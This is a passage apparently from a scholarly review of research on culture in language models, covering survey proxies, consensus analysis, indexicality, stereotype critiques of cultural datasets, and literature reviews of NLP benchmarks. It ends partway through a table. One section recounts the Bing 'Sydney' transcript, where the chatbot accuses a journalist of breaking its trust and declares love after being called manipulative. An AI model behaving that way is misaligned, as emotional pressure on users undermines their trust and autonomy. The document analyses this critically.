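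Taras and colleagues argue that country is a good proxy for culture only if people within a country have similar values and people in different countries have different ones. Schools, laws and media are often national, which gives some reason to expect this. But many borders were drawn with little regard for culture. For example, the British created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to talk about the cultures of professions, social classes, and free or oppressed societies. Grouping people by political freedom still groups them by country, though, because political freedom is a characteristic of countries.

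They limit their conclusion to values of the kind Hofstede measured, and say that country may even be the best proxy for language, customs and objects. If the only information a chatbot has about a user is that they live in Japan, that is a good basis for advice on how to wrap a wedding envelope but a weak one for assuming that the user defers to authority.

### Finding the answers without an answer key

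A researcher who asks a dozen people in Medan how much an uncle should give at a wedding has no official answer to check theirs against. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) shows how to estimate both the answers and each person's knowledge from the pattern of agreement among the responses. The paper starts from Goodenough's view of culture, which Geertz attacked. A. Kimball Romney was an anthropologist, and a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024) credits him with training and influencing dozens of others.

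The method rests on the idea that people who know a subject give the same answers, while people who are guessing scatter. Suppose each question has L possible answers, and call the chance that a person knows the right one their competence, D. Someone who doesn't know picks at random. Two people with competences D1 and D2 then agree with probability

D1·D2 + (1 − D1·D2)/L

Take four possible answers, and two informants called Rosa and Tomás with competences of 0.8 and 0.5. They can agree in four ways:

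- Both know the answer: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.
- Rosa knows it and Tomás guesses it: 0.8 × 0.5 × ¼ = 0.10.
- Tomás knows it and Rosa guesses it: 0.5 × 0.2 × ¼ = 0.025.
- Neither knows it and they make the same guess: 0.2 × 0.5 × ¼ = 0.025.

The total is 0.55, which is also what the formula gives: 0.40 + 0.60/4.

A researcher has to work backwards from agreement to competence. She sees that Rosa and Tomás agree on 55% of the questions, corrects for guessing, and finds that their competences multiply to 0.40. She can't tell from this who knows more, so she adds a third informant, Marta, and finds products of 0.48 for Rosa and Marta and 0.30 for Tomás and Marta. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.48 and dividing by 0.30 gives 0.64, the square of Rosa's competence, so Rosa's competence is 0.8. Real responses are noisier, so researchers use more people and find the competences that best fit all the pairs. They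 then infer the shared answers, giving more weight to people with higher competence.

Romney and colleagues tested this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competence they estimated for each student without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with the competence they calculated from the key. The method recovered 39 of the 40 answers, missing one because most of the students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. With only four students, two of them weak, it recovered 37.

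The model assumes three things: the same answers are right for all informants, informants answer independently, and the questions are about equally hard. If these assumptions hold, a single factor, competence, should explain nearly all of the pattern of agreement. A second factor of similar size may mean that the informants belong to different cultures or share no knowledge of the subject.

Susan Weller asked 24 people in a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases. When she asked which diseases are contagious, the main factor explained 69% of the variance in their answers and the next one 8%, and all 24 said that measles was contagious. She also asked which diseases need "hot" or "cold" remedies, a distinction that anthropologists had often described as a shared belief in Latin America. The top two factors for those answers explained 23% and 20% of the variance, and informants split 13 to 10 on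 measles. The researchers concluded that the informants had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies. Someone writing a quiz on Guatemala from the ethnographic literature might well have included a question on these remedies, with one answer marked correct.

The check can't detect a mistake that all the informants share, though. If every informant in Tehran imagines a formal dinner when asked about refusing rice, they will agree strongly on an answer that is wrong for a meal at a sister's home. The method also doesn't suit questions about personal preference, which have no right answer.

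### Whether people keep their attitudes

Some scholars suspect that people make up survey answers on the spot, or change their minds so often that the answers soon go out of date. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions that the General Social Survey put to the same American adults three times over four years. They examined whether people keep updating their views, so that each change lasts until something else moves them, or have settled dispositions, so that their answers vary around a fixed point.

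The third interview helps to separate lasting changes of opinion from temporary ones. In one example, 2,259 people said whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape, and 257 of them changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If their views were settled, about half of the 257, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, under 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change.

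Most questions gave similar results, and 75 showed no sign of lasting change. The main exceptions included all six questions on gay rights, a subject on which many politicians changed position in those years, and questions about behavior that other people help to maintain, such as going to church. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that careless answers look the same as temporary changes, so the method may miss some lasting change.

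Four years is also a short time. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six longer-running surveys and found lasting change on most questions. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, describe those changes as small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. They combined 609 questions from five countries. After setting aside random fluctuation, they attributed a median of 9% of the remaining variation to people changing during the survey, and the rest to differences between people that stayed stable over that period. All five countries are rich and Western, so the pattern may not hold where life has changed faster.

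A society can change a great deal even if few adults change their minds. In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later that view had become so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Much change of this kind probably happens as older people die and younger ones replace them. Anyone updating a cultural dataset should therefore recruit young adults each time, since going back to the same respondents would miss most of the change.

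These studies show that people give an interviewer fairly stable answers. They don't show that people act on them.

### What hotels wrote and what they did

In the early 1930s the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Asians was widespread. They stopped at 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later he wrote to ask these businesses whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

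The comparison has serious flaws. Nearly half of the businesses didn't reply. The person who answered the letter may not have been the clerk at the desk. The letter asked about Chinese people in general, whereas the clerk had met two well-dressed people who spoke good English and were travelling with a white professor. LaPiere tried to reduce his own influence by sending them in ahead of him when he could.

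LaPiere defined an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so for him the gap in the study lay between people's real attitudes and what a questionnaire records. Readers often take the study as proof that attitudes don't guide behaviour, which Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, call a misinterpretation.

Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian published a better-controlled comparison in 2005. Young men posing as job applicants had approached employers in Milwaukee, some of them claiming a drug conviction. Employers called back 17% of the white applicants with a conviction and 5% of the black ones. In a later telephone survey, over 60% of the employers said they would be likely to hire an applicant with a drug conviction, whether he was black or white. Part of the gap may exist because employers can be willing to hire someone but still prefer another applicant, but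 that doesn't explain why the racial difference in callbacks was missing from the survey answers.

### Is talk cheap?

In "Talk Is Cheap" (2014), the ethnographers Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan accused many sociologists of an "attitudinal fallacy", the mistake of inferring what people do from what they say. In their view, behavior depends on the situation and the other people in it, so researchers who want to explain behavior should observe it. An interview is also a situation, in which people try to give a sensible account of themselves.

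Stephen Vaisey replied that the attitudinal fallacy is itself a fallacy, arguing that Jerolmack and Khan had confused two kinds of consistency between what people say and what they do. If everyone in a town claims to attend church twice as often as they do, their answers are wrong about how often people go but still show who goes more often than whom. Researchers can use such answers to find out which people are more likely to do something. In Vaisey's earlier work, American teenagers' answers to one question about how they decide between right and wrong helped to predict their behaviour more than two years later.

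LaPiere's data can't settle this argument because 250 of the 251 businesses served the couple, which left almost no variation in conduct for the letters to predict. Pager and Quillian's results count more against Vaisey's position, because employers who said they were willing to hire a former offender were hardly more likely than other employers to have called one back. Other research has found moderate correlations between attitudes and behaviour, generally stronger when the question closely matches the act. Vaisey therefore seems right that stated attitudes often carry some information about conduct, but Jerolmack and Khan are right that nobody should assume this without checking.

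### Uses that the evidence supports

Surveys are most reliable when researchers want to know people's stated opinions. Even LaPiere thought that an honest answer to "Do you believe in God?" reveals all there is to measure. If a user asks a chatbot what Indonesians think about divorce, a good national survey is a better source than a novel or a year in one village, provided that the chatbot reports the range of answers as well as the average. Surveys can also show how two countries differ on average, and how young adults differ from their grandparents. Researchers who ask a language model survey questions can fairly compare its answers with what a population tells interviewers, but not with how that population behaves.

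Questions about customs need a different check. Before marking one answer as correct, test developers could ask a dozen or so local people independently and see whether a single factor explains their agreement. Where people disagree, as with the hot and cold remedies, the developers should drop the question or record the disagreement.

The evidence gives much less support for inferring a user's values from their nationality, or for predicting what someone will do on a particular occasion. Even if a survey found that most people in Medan say family matters more than money, the uncle would still not know whether his older sister would be offended by 200,000 rupiah.

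## What text can teach about culture

Language models learn about weddings in Medan mostly from text that people wrote for many different reasons. A cousin who messages the family to ask what everyone is giving is following the custom, while a travel blogger who explains that Indonesians give cash in envelopes is describing it. Scholars who study language in social life carefully distinguish these two kinds of writing, and critics of cultural datasets have based a strong objection on that distinction.

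### Pop, soda and two kinds of fact

An American who asks for a "pop" rather than a "soda" probably grew up in the Midwest. The word points to this even though the speaker isn't trying to tell anyone. Linguistic anthropologists call this indexicality. A word, an accent or a gesture can index where someone comes from, what job they do or how they feel about the person they're talking to, and what it indexes depends on the situation.

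Silverstein (2003), in *Indexical order and the dialectics of sociolinguistic life*, divided indexicality into orders. The link between saying "pop" and coming from the Midwest is first-order and exists whether or not anybody has noticed it. Once people notice, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes a second-order fact that they can joke about or use. A candidate from Connecticut might order a pop in Iowa to sound down to earth. Voters who see through this may start to hear "pop" from a politician as pandering, and further meanings can build on that one.

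What people do can differ from what outsiders believe they do. Most people in Milwaukee and St. Louis say "soda", although both cities are in the Midwest, where "pop" is more common. A linguist who listened to people ordering drinks there would soon find this out, but one who asked Californians how Midwesterners talk probably wouldn't.

In a 2008 paper, the linguist Penelope Eckert added that one form can have a range of related meanings, which she called its indexical field. Her main example was the "t" at the end of a word like "right". Americans often swallow it, and those who pronounce it with an audible puff of air may sound educated, British, annoyed or prissy. She drew on studies that had found this "t" among Orthodox Jewish boys who had studied at a religious academy, proudly nerdy girls at a Californian high school, and a gay medical student playing the diva at a barbecue. In a later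 account, Eckert explains that such meanings build up as people talk, because listeners connect a way of speaking with whatever they notice about the speaker at that moment.

*Identity and interaction* (Bucholtz and Hall, 2005) combined these ideas into five principles about identity. All five appear in an exchange that the anthropologist Norma Mendoza-Denton recorded between two Latina high school students from rival gangs. Lupe asked Patricia in Spanish what she was looking at, and Patricia told her in English not to bother with Spanish because Lupe's wasn't that good.

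- Emergence: people produce identities by interacting. Lupe was claiming to be properly Mexican by choosing Spanish, and Patricia was contesting the claim.
- Positionality: identities exist at several levels at once. The girls were Latina, students at one school, members of particular gangs and, for the moment, opponents.
- Indexicality: signs such as a language, a posture or a style of make-up point to these identities.
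- Relationality: an identity gets its meaning from its relation to others. Here the issue was which girl was the more authentic.
- Partialness: any account of an identity is incomplete, including the one that Mendoza-Denton gave.

The girls disagreed about Lupe, but both treated good Spanish as a sign of being Mexican, which strengthened the link between the two. A dataset entry reading "Mexican Americans value Spanish" would be true of both girls but would leave out their disagreement.

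### From online talk to stereotypes

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) uses indexicality to criticise datasets of statements about cultures that developers find on social media and the web or generate with a language model. The entries generally have the form "In this group, this belief is widely accepted." For example, a developer might condense several hundred posts about tipping in Japan into "In Japan, people consider tipping rude."

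The entry is second-order evidence, though it looks like a first-order fact about Japan because it connects a group with a trait. It comes from people who had noticed waiters turning down tips, associated the habit with the Japanese and thought it worth posting about. The developer never observed the habit directly. The posters may also be an unrepresentative group, such as tourists just back from a holiday or foreign residents discussing culture shock. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model can learn only stereotypes from such data, and that the data mainly record how the posters see the world.

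Zhou and colleagues take the term "stereotype" from the sociolinguist William Labov, who used it for a linguistic form that people talk about. A stereotype in this sense need not be false or insulting. Zhou and colleagues also don't dismiss the datasets, because second-order ideas usually grow out of first-order habits and so carry some information about those habits.

If the argument is right, habits nobody comments on will be missing, however many posts a developer collects, and some entries will describe habits that have died out. For example, people still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sports, a style once associated with the city's immigrant, working-class, industrial past, though many Pittsburghers now work in hospitals and universities.

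Even an accurate entry can't settle what a sign means on a given occasion. Zhou and colleagues cite Elaine Chun's research on Asian American high school students who sometimes put on a "foreign" accent. A student might do this to help her immigrant parents understand her, or to make fun of someone at school.

### Does the argument cover ordinary conversation?

The word "only" in the conclusion is too strong even for posts about culture. A woman in Medan who writes that her family gave 300,000 rupiah last month is talking about a custom, but she is also reporting something her family did, so her post is better evidence than a tourist's. A developer who condenses both posts into one entry loses this difference.

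The argument also applies beyond social media. Experts who write quiz questions are making statements about culture, as were the Guatemalans who told Susan Weller which diseases need hot remedies. Consensus analysis can show that informants state the same rule, but not that they follow it.

A model can also learn about a group from ordinary conversation that doesn't describe the group. A man who writes on a Cleveland football forum that he spilled pop on the couch isn't commenting on Midwesterners, but a model trained to predict such posts can learn that "pop" is more likely there than on a forum for Boston fans. It learns this first-order link from how people use the word. The stereotype argument depends on the data being comments on cultures, so it doesn't by itself apply to a model trained on conversation.

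*The Thick Machine*, a 2022 paper by Anders Munk and colleagues, gives some idea of how much a model can learn from use. They trained a neural network on 175,000 Facebook comments to predict which emoji reaction went with each comment, and asked people to compete against it. The network and the people were both right about half the time, and they tended to make the same mistakes. The researchers suggested that ethnographers could use the network's failures to find ambiguous situations that deserve a closer look. But the people in the experiment also saw only the text, and someone who knew the commenters might have done better than both.

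Models also pick up prejudices from the way people use language. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models, including GPT-4, short texts in African American English and in standard American English, none of which mentioned race, and asked what the writers were like. The models associated African American English with worse qualities, such as laziness, and with less prestigious jobs. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the models' answers were much more favourable. The models had clearly learned what a dialect indexes without any statement about a group in front of them. But they had learned how prejudiced listeners hear the dialect, which is poor evidence of what its speakers are like. Conversation therefore contains second-order ideas too, and removing explicit generalisations from the training data would probably not remove them.

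Text also leaves out much of what everyone present can see or already knows, because people seldom write it down. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme found in 2013 that a large collection of web text mentioned people murdering more often than people inhaling. A family chat about a wedding may contain "same as last time?" and "ok" without the sum or the reason for it. Zhou and colleagues want datasets that include more of the surroundings, and mention one that records conversations during a game along with the state of play. They also want researchers to study how people contest norms, for instance in comment threads where votes show who agreed. Developers now train many models on images, audio and video as well, which should supply some of the missing gestures and tones of voice.

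Second-order knowledge is a source of contamination, but it is also useful. In a 2018 lecture, published as *The dialectics of indexical semiosis*, Silverstein argued that people need shared ideas about what indexical signs mean to make sense of them, and that talk about social life influences those ideas. A chatbot that knew who says "pop" but didn't know the stereotype couldn't explain why the candidate's order annoyed people in Iowa. A chatbot therefore needs both kinds of knowledge and some way to keep them apart.

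### Building for a stated use and audience

Zhou and colleagues think developers are a long way from building models with general cultural competence. In the meantime, they suggest a more modest goal, localization, which means adapting a product to a stated use and audience. Software companies did this long before machine translation worked well, by translating the menus and messages a program needed into the languages they had decided to support.

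Developers who specify what a product is for can narrow what they need to know about culture. A shopping agent must avoid buying food that breaks its user's religious rules, and an image generator asked to draw money should show the local currency, but neither needs a theory of culture. The use also affects how far a product should adapt. A recipe app can safely suggest ingredients that are easier to find locally. A health chatbot that changed its advice because of a patient's ethnicity could easily insult or harm someone, so Zhou and colleagues think it might do better to show humility about the limits of its knowledge.

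Developers who state their audience have to choose groups for a reason. For a health chatbot, the important difference between users might be how much they know about medicine, and nationality is a poor measure of that. Developers who offer a website in "Spanish" also choose whose Spanish to use, and Zhou and colleagues want them to make such choices openly.

Localization suits products with a single use. The uncle in Medan was using a general chatbot, whose developer had probably never listed elderly Batak men as an audience or wedding envelopes as a use. An hour later, he may ask the same chatbot about blood pressure tablets. A company could study what people in Indonesia ask most often and localize those uses one at a time, but that would leave the rarer questions uncovered. The problem of groups that Gupta and Ferguson raised would also remain, because an audience is still a group with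 a boundary. But localization at least gives people a purpose by which to judge whether the boundary makes sense.

### Learning by living among people

The British sociologist Harry Collins has argued for decades that people acquire the most important knowledge by spending time with those who already have it. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using only published articles. The successful laboratories had been in contact with people who had already built one, and those people often couldn't say exactly what they were passing on.

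In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins applied this to computers. He claimed that no computer would be fluent in a human language and pass a demanding conversation test unless it was fully embedded in human society, and that incremental improvements to the techniques of the time would not achieve that embedding. Chatbots now converse fluently and at length on almost any subject without being embedded in a society in his sense, so his claim about fluency looks wrong unless the test is very demanding.

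Collins's experiments suggest how far talk alone could take a learner. He had spent about thirty years among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. In 2006 he and one of these physicists answered the same questions in writing, and nine other physicists tried to tell which answers came from their colleague. Seven couldn't decide and two picked Collins. He and his colleagues also found that colour-blind people could pass as having normal colour vision, because they had grown up among people who talk about colours, but that people with normal vision could not pass as colour-blind.

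Collins calls this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice without being able to do it. This gives some reason to hope that a model can learn from language about things it has never done. But Collins learned by talking with physicists who could correct him, while a model in pretraining mostly reads text addressed to other people.

In a later paper, *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge*, he acknowledged the models' startling progress with language but now argued that learning from the internet is not the same as socialization. A child learns early on, from people she depends on, that lying about some things is unforgivable. A model gets something like an upbringing only after it has learned from the internet, when annotators and engineers try to bring it into line with accepted ethics. He allowed that future systems might acquire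 an equivalent of childhood socialization if they learned to understand speech and recognize objects well enough. Until then, he wanted people to watch closely who is socializing the models.

### Meaning made between a user and a chatbot

*Toward cultural interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2025) starts from the conversation and leaves aside what the machine understands. Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, who are an anthropologist, a scholar of science and technology, and a computer scientist, hold that speakers use shared conventions to make meaning together as they converse. On this view, a chatbot can help make meaning even if it has no intentions or feelings.

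Their evidence is a single transcript from February 2023, in which the journalist Kevin Roose talked to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney. When Roose asked for the name, the chatbot apologised and said it was confidential. Linguists who study politeness would call this a textbook refusal, because someone who doesn't answer a question should give a reason. Roose was ruder by the same standard. He ignored several of the chatbot's questions about him without giving a reason, and pressed it to continue after it had asked to change the subject.

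Jones and colleagues pay particular attention to how the chatbot repeated Roose's words, rather mechanically at first and later to contradict him. When he said that vulnerability is often the key to forming relationships, it replied that vulnerability is often the key to forming trust, and accused him of breaking its trust. It then asked whether it could tell him a secret, as people do before a confession, and declared that it loved him. When Roose accused it of "love-bombing" (overwhelming someone with affection to manipulate them), it said that it wanted to "love-learn" him instead.

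Microsoft's chief technology officer spoke of a "hallucinatory path". Jones and colleagues find the declaration hasty but not senseless, because Roose had spent the conversation asking for intimacy and secrets while giving little back. They conclude that the model had learned much of what the anthropologist Dell Hymes called communicative competence, the ability to speak in ways that suit the culture and the occasion.

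One transcript is only limited evidence for that conclusion. This one became famous because it was strange, and it comes from American English, whose conversational habits the training data must have covered especially well. Jones and colleagues concede that without looking inside the network they can only guess why the chatbot declared its love when it did. They also mention commentators who thought the chatbot was following a familiar science fiction plot about a machine with secret desires. If so, part of its performance came from stories people tell about AI, which fits the stereotype argument quite well.

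Zhou and colleagues give an example on the other side, in which Google's NotebookLM turned a scientific paper into a podcast with two artificial hosts. One host asked the other to think of old Hollywood films, "the ones your grandma might watch". Between people, this would build rapport by appealing to a shared kind of memory. Zhou and colleagues think the remark fails here because neither host has a grandmother. In practice, its effect probably depends on the listener. Someone who takes the hosts for people may well warm to them, and someone who knows they are artificial may still find the comparison helpful.

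Jones and colleagues are cautious about other cultures. They cite research on speakers of Kaluli in Papua New Guinea, who prefer to talk at the same time and weave their speech together. A chatbot that waits for the user to finish before answering has a Western idea of good conversation built into its interface, whatever language it uses. They also point out that some languages require speakers to mark how they know something, for instance whether they saw it or only heard about it. It isn't obvious which form a chatbot should use.

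### Sign systems and summaries

Michael Castelle of the University of Warwick tried to connect the design of language models with anthropology in a 2022 workshop paper, *Sapir's Thought-Grooves and Whorf's Tensors*. Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf were American linguists who believed that a language and its speakers' habits of thought are closely linked. Neural networks store what they have learned in tensors, which are arrays of numbers.

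Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Some earlier systems gave each word a single fixed list of numbers, so "pop" had the same list in every sentence. A transformer recalculates the numbers for each word from the words around it, so "pop" gets different numbers next to "fridge", "charts" and "my". This appeals to anyone who thinks meaning depends on context. Zhou and colleagues cite Castelle's suggestion that language models are good at learning sign systems in general, and ask whether researchers could build models that learn social meaning as well as dictionary meaning. However, a transformer's context is only what developers or users put into it, while Silverstein's idea of context included who was in the room and what they thought was going on.

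In a later commentary, *Is Language Social Action?* (2026), Castelle argues that his fellow sociologists have given language too small a part in their theories. He wants them to repair this "linguistic deficit" before they simulate societies with chatbots in the hope of a new social physics.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, psychologist Alison Gopnik, statistician Cosma Shalizi and sociologist James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that people should treat large models as a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than as intelligent agents in the making. These technologies let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and leaves most of it out. A language model likewise condenses an enormous body of writing into something a person can consult.

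If that is right, it is more useful to ask whose writing a model condenses, what gets lost and who decides than to ask whether the model "understands" Batak weddings. People already ask such questions about encyclopedias and censuses. The comparison fits the stereotype argument, since both treat a model's output as evidence about the people who wrote the text. It fits a conversation less well, because a census can't hold one, or coin a word in the middle of an argument as the Bing chatbot did. Farrell and colleagues could reply that the chatbot was recombining other people's lovers' quarrels. Jones and colleagues would agree about the source of the material, but would say that human speakers also use conventions they didn't invent.

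### Thick description by machine

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on what institutions could do with language models than on what the models know about culture. It draws on the political scientist James C. Scott's argument that states can only see what they have first standardised. Similarly, a music service records which songs a person plays, but not whether the person is working or having friends round. Hospitals count readmissions, and schools record test scores. They would learn more about what matters to people from Geertz's thick description, but no health service can afford an ethnographer for every ward.

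Kommers and colleagues think that language models could do part of this work, together with human experts. Their most concrete proposal concerns qualitative coding, in which researchers write a detailed description of something they are looking for, such as signs of distress in a post, and then score each text for it. Assistants often do the scoring, but an expert has to write a new scheme for every study. Kommers and colleagues want models to draft the schemes too, while professional coders check a sample. They list five challenges:

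- Meaning exists only in context, and adding the country or the language as an extra column does not supply it.
- There is no single correct interpretation, so a system should keep several. They mention research on political dog whistles, in which models could tell a phrase's coded meaning from its innocent one.
- Interpreters need both lived experience and critical distance. A gambler and a computer scientist will describe a slot machine differently, and neither description can replace the other.
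- What something means is a different question from how meaningful it is. A score of nine out of ten for a wedding doesn't reveal what the guest valued about it.
- People keep making new meanings, and models that describe culture will affect it in turn.

The first challenge is probably the hardest. A model that receives only "uncle gave 200,000 rupiah" can write a rich paragraph about duty and pride, but it has to take the details from other weddings. In Geertz's terms, it would be describing a wink without having seen whether the boy was twitching. Such a paragraph could do more harm than the figure alone, because a hospital manager or a welfare officer may not realise that the context is invented. The coding proposal also ends in numbers, typically a score from zero to three, so the last step would remove much of the thick description.

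Kommers and colleagues anticipate several objections. A system might only appear to escape standardisation, making the standardisation harder to spot. If the system did work, governments could use it to search people's writing for disloyal thoughts. Powerful institutions might also not want to use it well. They answer this last objection by saying that political solutions will need the technology to exist first, which is a weak reply to the worry about surveillance.

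### What would settle the disagreement

Linguistic anthropologists came to this debate late, as some of them acknowledge. In *Language machines*, Lamoureaux, Castelle and Weichselbraun (2026) introduce a special issue of the *Journal of Linguistic Anthropology* on language models. They trace how the field came to sideline language technologies, and blame both the boundaries between disciplines and the field's own ideas about language. They want colleagues to study models as technologies embedded in social life. The journal's editor announced the first six articles in February (Babel, 2026, *New Special Issue (Language Machines) and Virtual Issues published in the JLA!*). In April, the *Journal of the Royal Anthropological Institute* published a collection on the same subject (Nakassis, 2026, *JRAI thematic cluster*). Computer scientists who ignored this field before 2026 missed plenty of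 work on language and culture, but no large literature on language models.

Some of the rival views could all be true, because they answer different questions. Others make predictions that researchers could test.

The easiest thing to check is how far the stereotype argument applies, using groups whose habits differ from their reputation. Researchers could ask a model how Midwesterners talk, and separately have it continue a diary by someone in Milwaukee. If it answered "pop" to the question but wrote "soda" in the diary, it would have learned both the stereotype and the local usage. If it wrote "pop" both times, it would have followed the stereotype over the local usage. A few hundred such cases, checked against recordings of real speech, would be much more informative than one. Researchers could also train two small models on the same conversations, add explicit statements about groups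 to the training data of only one, and compare the two.

Collins's method could be used to test his own claim. Elders in Medan could put written questions about weddings to three hidden respondents: a foreigner who married into a local family, another who had only read about Batak customs, and a model. If the elders mistook the model for the in-law, it would be hard to argue that fluency in a community's talk requires living in it. If they grouped it with the foreigner who had only read about the customs, Collins would have a good case. Repeating the test after a year or two would show whether the model falls behind as the language changes, as Collins expects of a learner outside the community.

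Jones and colleagues propose looking inside models as the next step. Researchers could search for the internal patterns that accompany an apology or a polite refusal, alter them and see whether the chatbot becomes ruder. They would need to do this in several languages. A pattern that made the chatbot polite in English but stiff or presumptuous in Javanese would mean that the model had learned American politeness and translated it.

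Kommers and colleagues write that researchers have yet to establish when a model's interpretations come close to a human expert's, and whether institutions can use such interpretations without oversimplifying them. A fair test would also have people who took part in the events judge the interpretations, since an expert may admire an account of a wedding that the bride's family finds absurd. The test should also leave out important facts on purpose, to show whether the model responds with questions about them or makes them up.

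Farrell and colleagues recommend a way of thinking about models, so no single experiment could refute them. Their comparison would be useful if it led people to effects they would otherwise have missed. For example, a researcher using it might check whether young people in Medan who ask a chatbot about wedding gifts begin to give the same amounts as one another, and whether their older relatives notice.

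## Reviews of papers and benchmarks

Critics often say that people who build cultural datasets ignore anthropology and sociology. Since 2024 several teams have tried to check this, most by reading dozens or hundreds of papers and one by looking closely at a small set of benchmarks. Their findings depend a good deal on which papers they picked and what they recorded about each one.

### How fast the field has grown

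In March 2026 Chakraborty and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers from the main NLP conferences and journals, for the words "culture" and "cultural". They found more than 700 papers from the previous two years. NLP as a whole has grown too, but *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025) also measures such papers as a share of all papers at the leading conferences, and describes a recent surge.

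The reviews have covered more papers as the field has grown, although they also differ in scope. Adilazuarda and colleagues read 90 papers in 2024, Liu and colleagues read 127, and Chakraborty and colleagues read 378 for their 2026 review. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (2024) covered more than 300, partly because it included work on images, video and audio. More than half of the papers in the 2026 review date from 2025, so the earlier reviews do not cover them.

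### What researchers measure in place of culture

Adilazuarda and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology and Google Scholar for words such as "culture", "norms", "values" and "ethics", and added papers from two other conferences. They sorted the results by hand and kept 90 papers from 2020 to 2024, all about language models and text. They planned to label each paper by its definition of culture, its method of testing models, and the languages and cultures it covered. No paper explicitly defined culture, so they instead recorded what kind of data each paper used to represent cultural differences.

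Of the papers, 37 used region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language, and 17 used both. Of the 55 that used a topic as a proxy, 25 dealt with emotions and values. Convenience probably explains some of this, since the World Values Survey provides ready-made questions and answers from many countries. In a typical study, researchers ask a model whether people in a named country think it is ever justifiable to claim government benefits they aren't entitled to, then compare the model's choice with the survey responses.

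Adilazuarda and colleagues found no studies on kinship, time or quantity, though all three vary widely between cultures. The man in Medan would have gained little from this research, because how much an uncle owes his nephew is a question about kinship and quantity. Liu and colleagues sorted datasets by the element of culture they covered, and their table has a similar gap. It lists 19 papers on norms and morals, but only five on relationships between people and three on what a speaker is trying to do, such as apologise or persuade.

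In the much larger sample that Chakraborty and colleagues read, 72.8% of papers used language as their main proxy, 22.2% used a country or region, and 5% used something else. This later review includes many papers on translation, where language is the obvious choice, so the figures don't show that researchers switched from countries to languages after 2024. The papers also covered languages very unevenly. Among papers that covered ten languages or fewer, over half included English, and all but nine of the 113 languages appeared fewer than 20 times.

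Grouping people by language or country hides differences that locals take for granted. Liu and colleagues give the example of tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north. The question of whether "Chinese" tofu pudding is sweet or salty therefore has no single right answer, whatever language a researcher asks it in.

### What authors admit about their own datasets

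Since about 2022, the main NLP conferences have required papers to include a limitations section. Zhou and colleagues read these sections in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 that explicitly mention culture.

The most commonly acknowledged limitation, in 40% of the papers, was that the dataset covered only a few cultures. About 37% acknowledged that their proxy was too narrow to represent culture or too coarse to show differences within a group, and 28% specifically mentioned differences within a group. About 14% acknowledged that they might have collected stereotypes as cultural knowledge, a problem that Zhou and colleagues address in their own argument about indexicality. Only 12% mentioned that culture changes while their dataset would not. Thirty-six percent of the papers used nationality as a proxy.

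Zhou and colleagues call the sample illustrative, and 12% of 57 papers is only seven. The figure covers only papers that mention their datasets going out of date. Most of the other 50 probably had the same problem, but their authors either didn't think of it or didn't think it worth mentioning.

NLP researchers may often admit to limited coverage because they can fix it by building another dataset with more countries. It is harder to admit that a country is a poor stand-in for a culture, because that casts doubt on the dataset they have just published. Yet they did say something like this in more than a third of the papers. Many evidently knew the anthropologists' main objection to their work and went ahead anyway, so a lack of awareness can't be the whole explanation.

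### Six faults in twenty benchmarks

AlKhamissi and colleagues chose to study a small sample closely, as anthropologists often do. They handpicked 20 benchmarks, looking for widely cited ones with different kinds of task, and say the set is not statistically representative. In an October 2025 preprint, they had called its coverage of culture representative and praised the quality of the data, which seemed inconsistent with the criticism that followed. They left out three datasets that they credit with real progress on the problems they describe, so their selection probably makes the field look somewhat worse than it is.

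They sort the benchmarks by how each one frames culture, using the same four categories that Sahu and colleagues applied to training data:

- Knowledge: culture is a set of facts. A benchmark called BLEnD, for example, might ask which dishes are typical at a child's birthday in Mexico.
- Preference: culture is a set of shared attitudes, which researchers take from surveys or from many people's pooled judgements. NormAd, which asks whether a piece of everyday behaviour is acceptable in each of 75 countries, belongs here.
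- Dynamics: culture is what people do in a particular situation. Moral Stories, a collection of short narratives about norms, intentions and consequences, is one of the examples.
- Bias: culture appears through stereotypes. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes about groups in the United States when a question leaves the answer open.

A benchmark can belong to more than one category, as BLEnD does. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that most of the prominent ones treat culture as knowledge or preference, the two framings furthest from the idea of culture as something people do.

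They then mark each benchmark for six faults. They don't add up the marks, but the totals are easy to work out from their table:

| Fault | Benchmarks marked, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| The material comes from platforms such as Reddit, X or Wikipedia, whose users are mostly Western, urban and male | 20 |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 |
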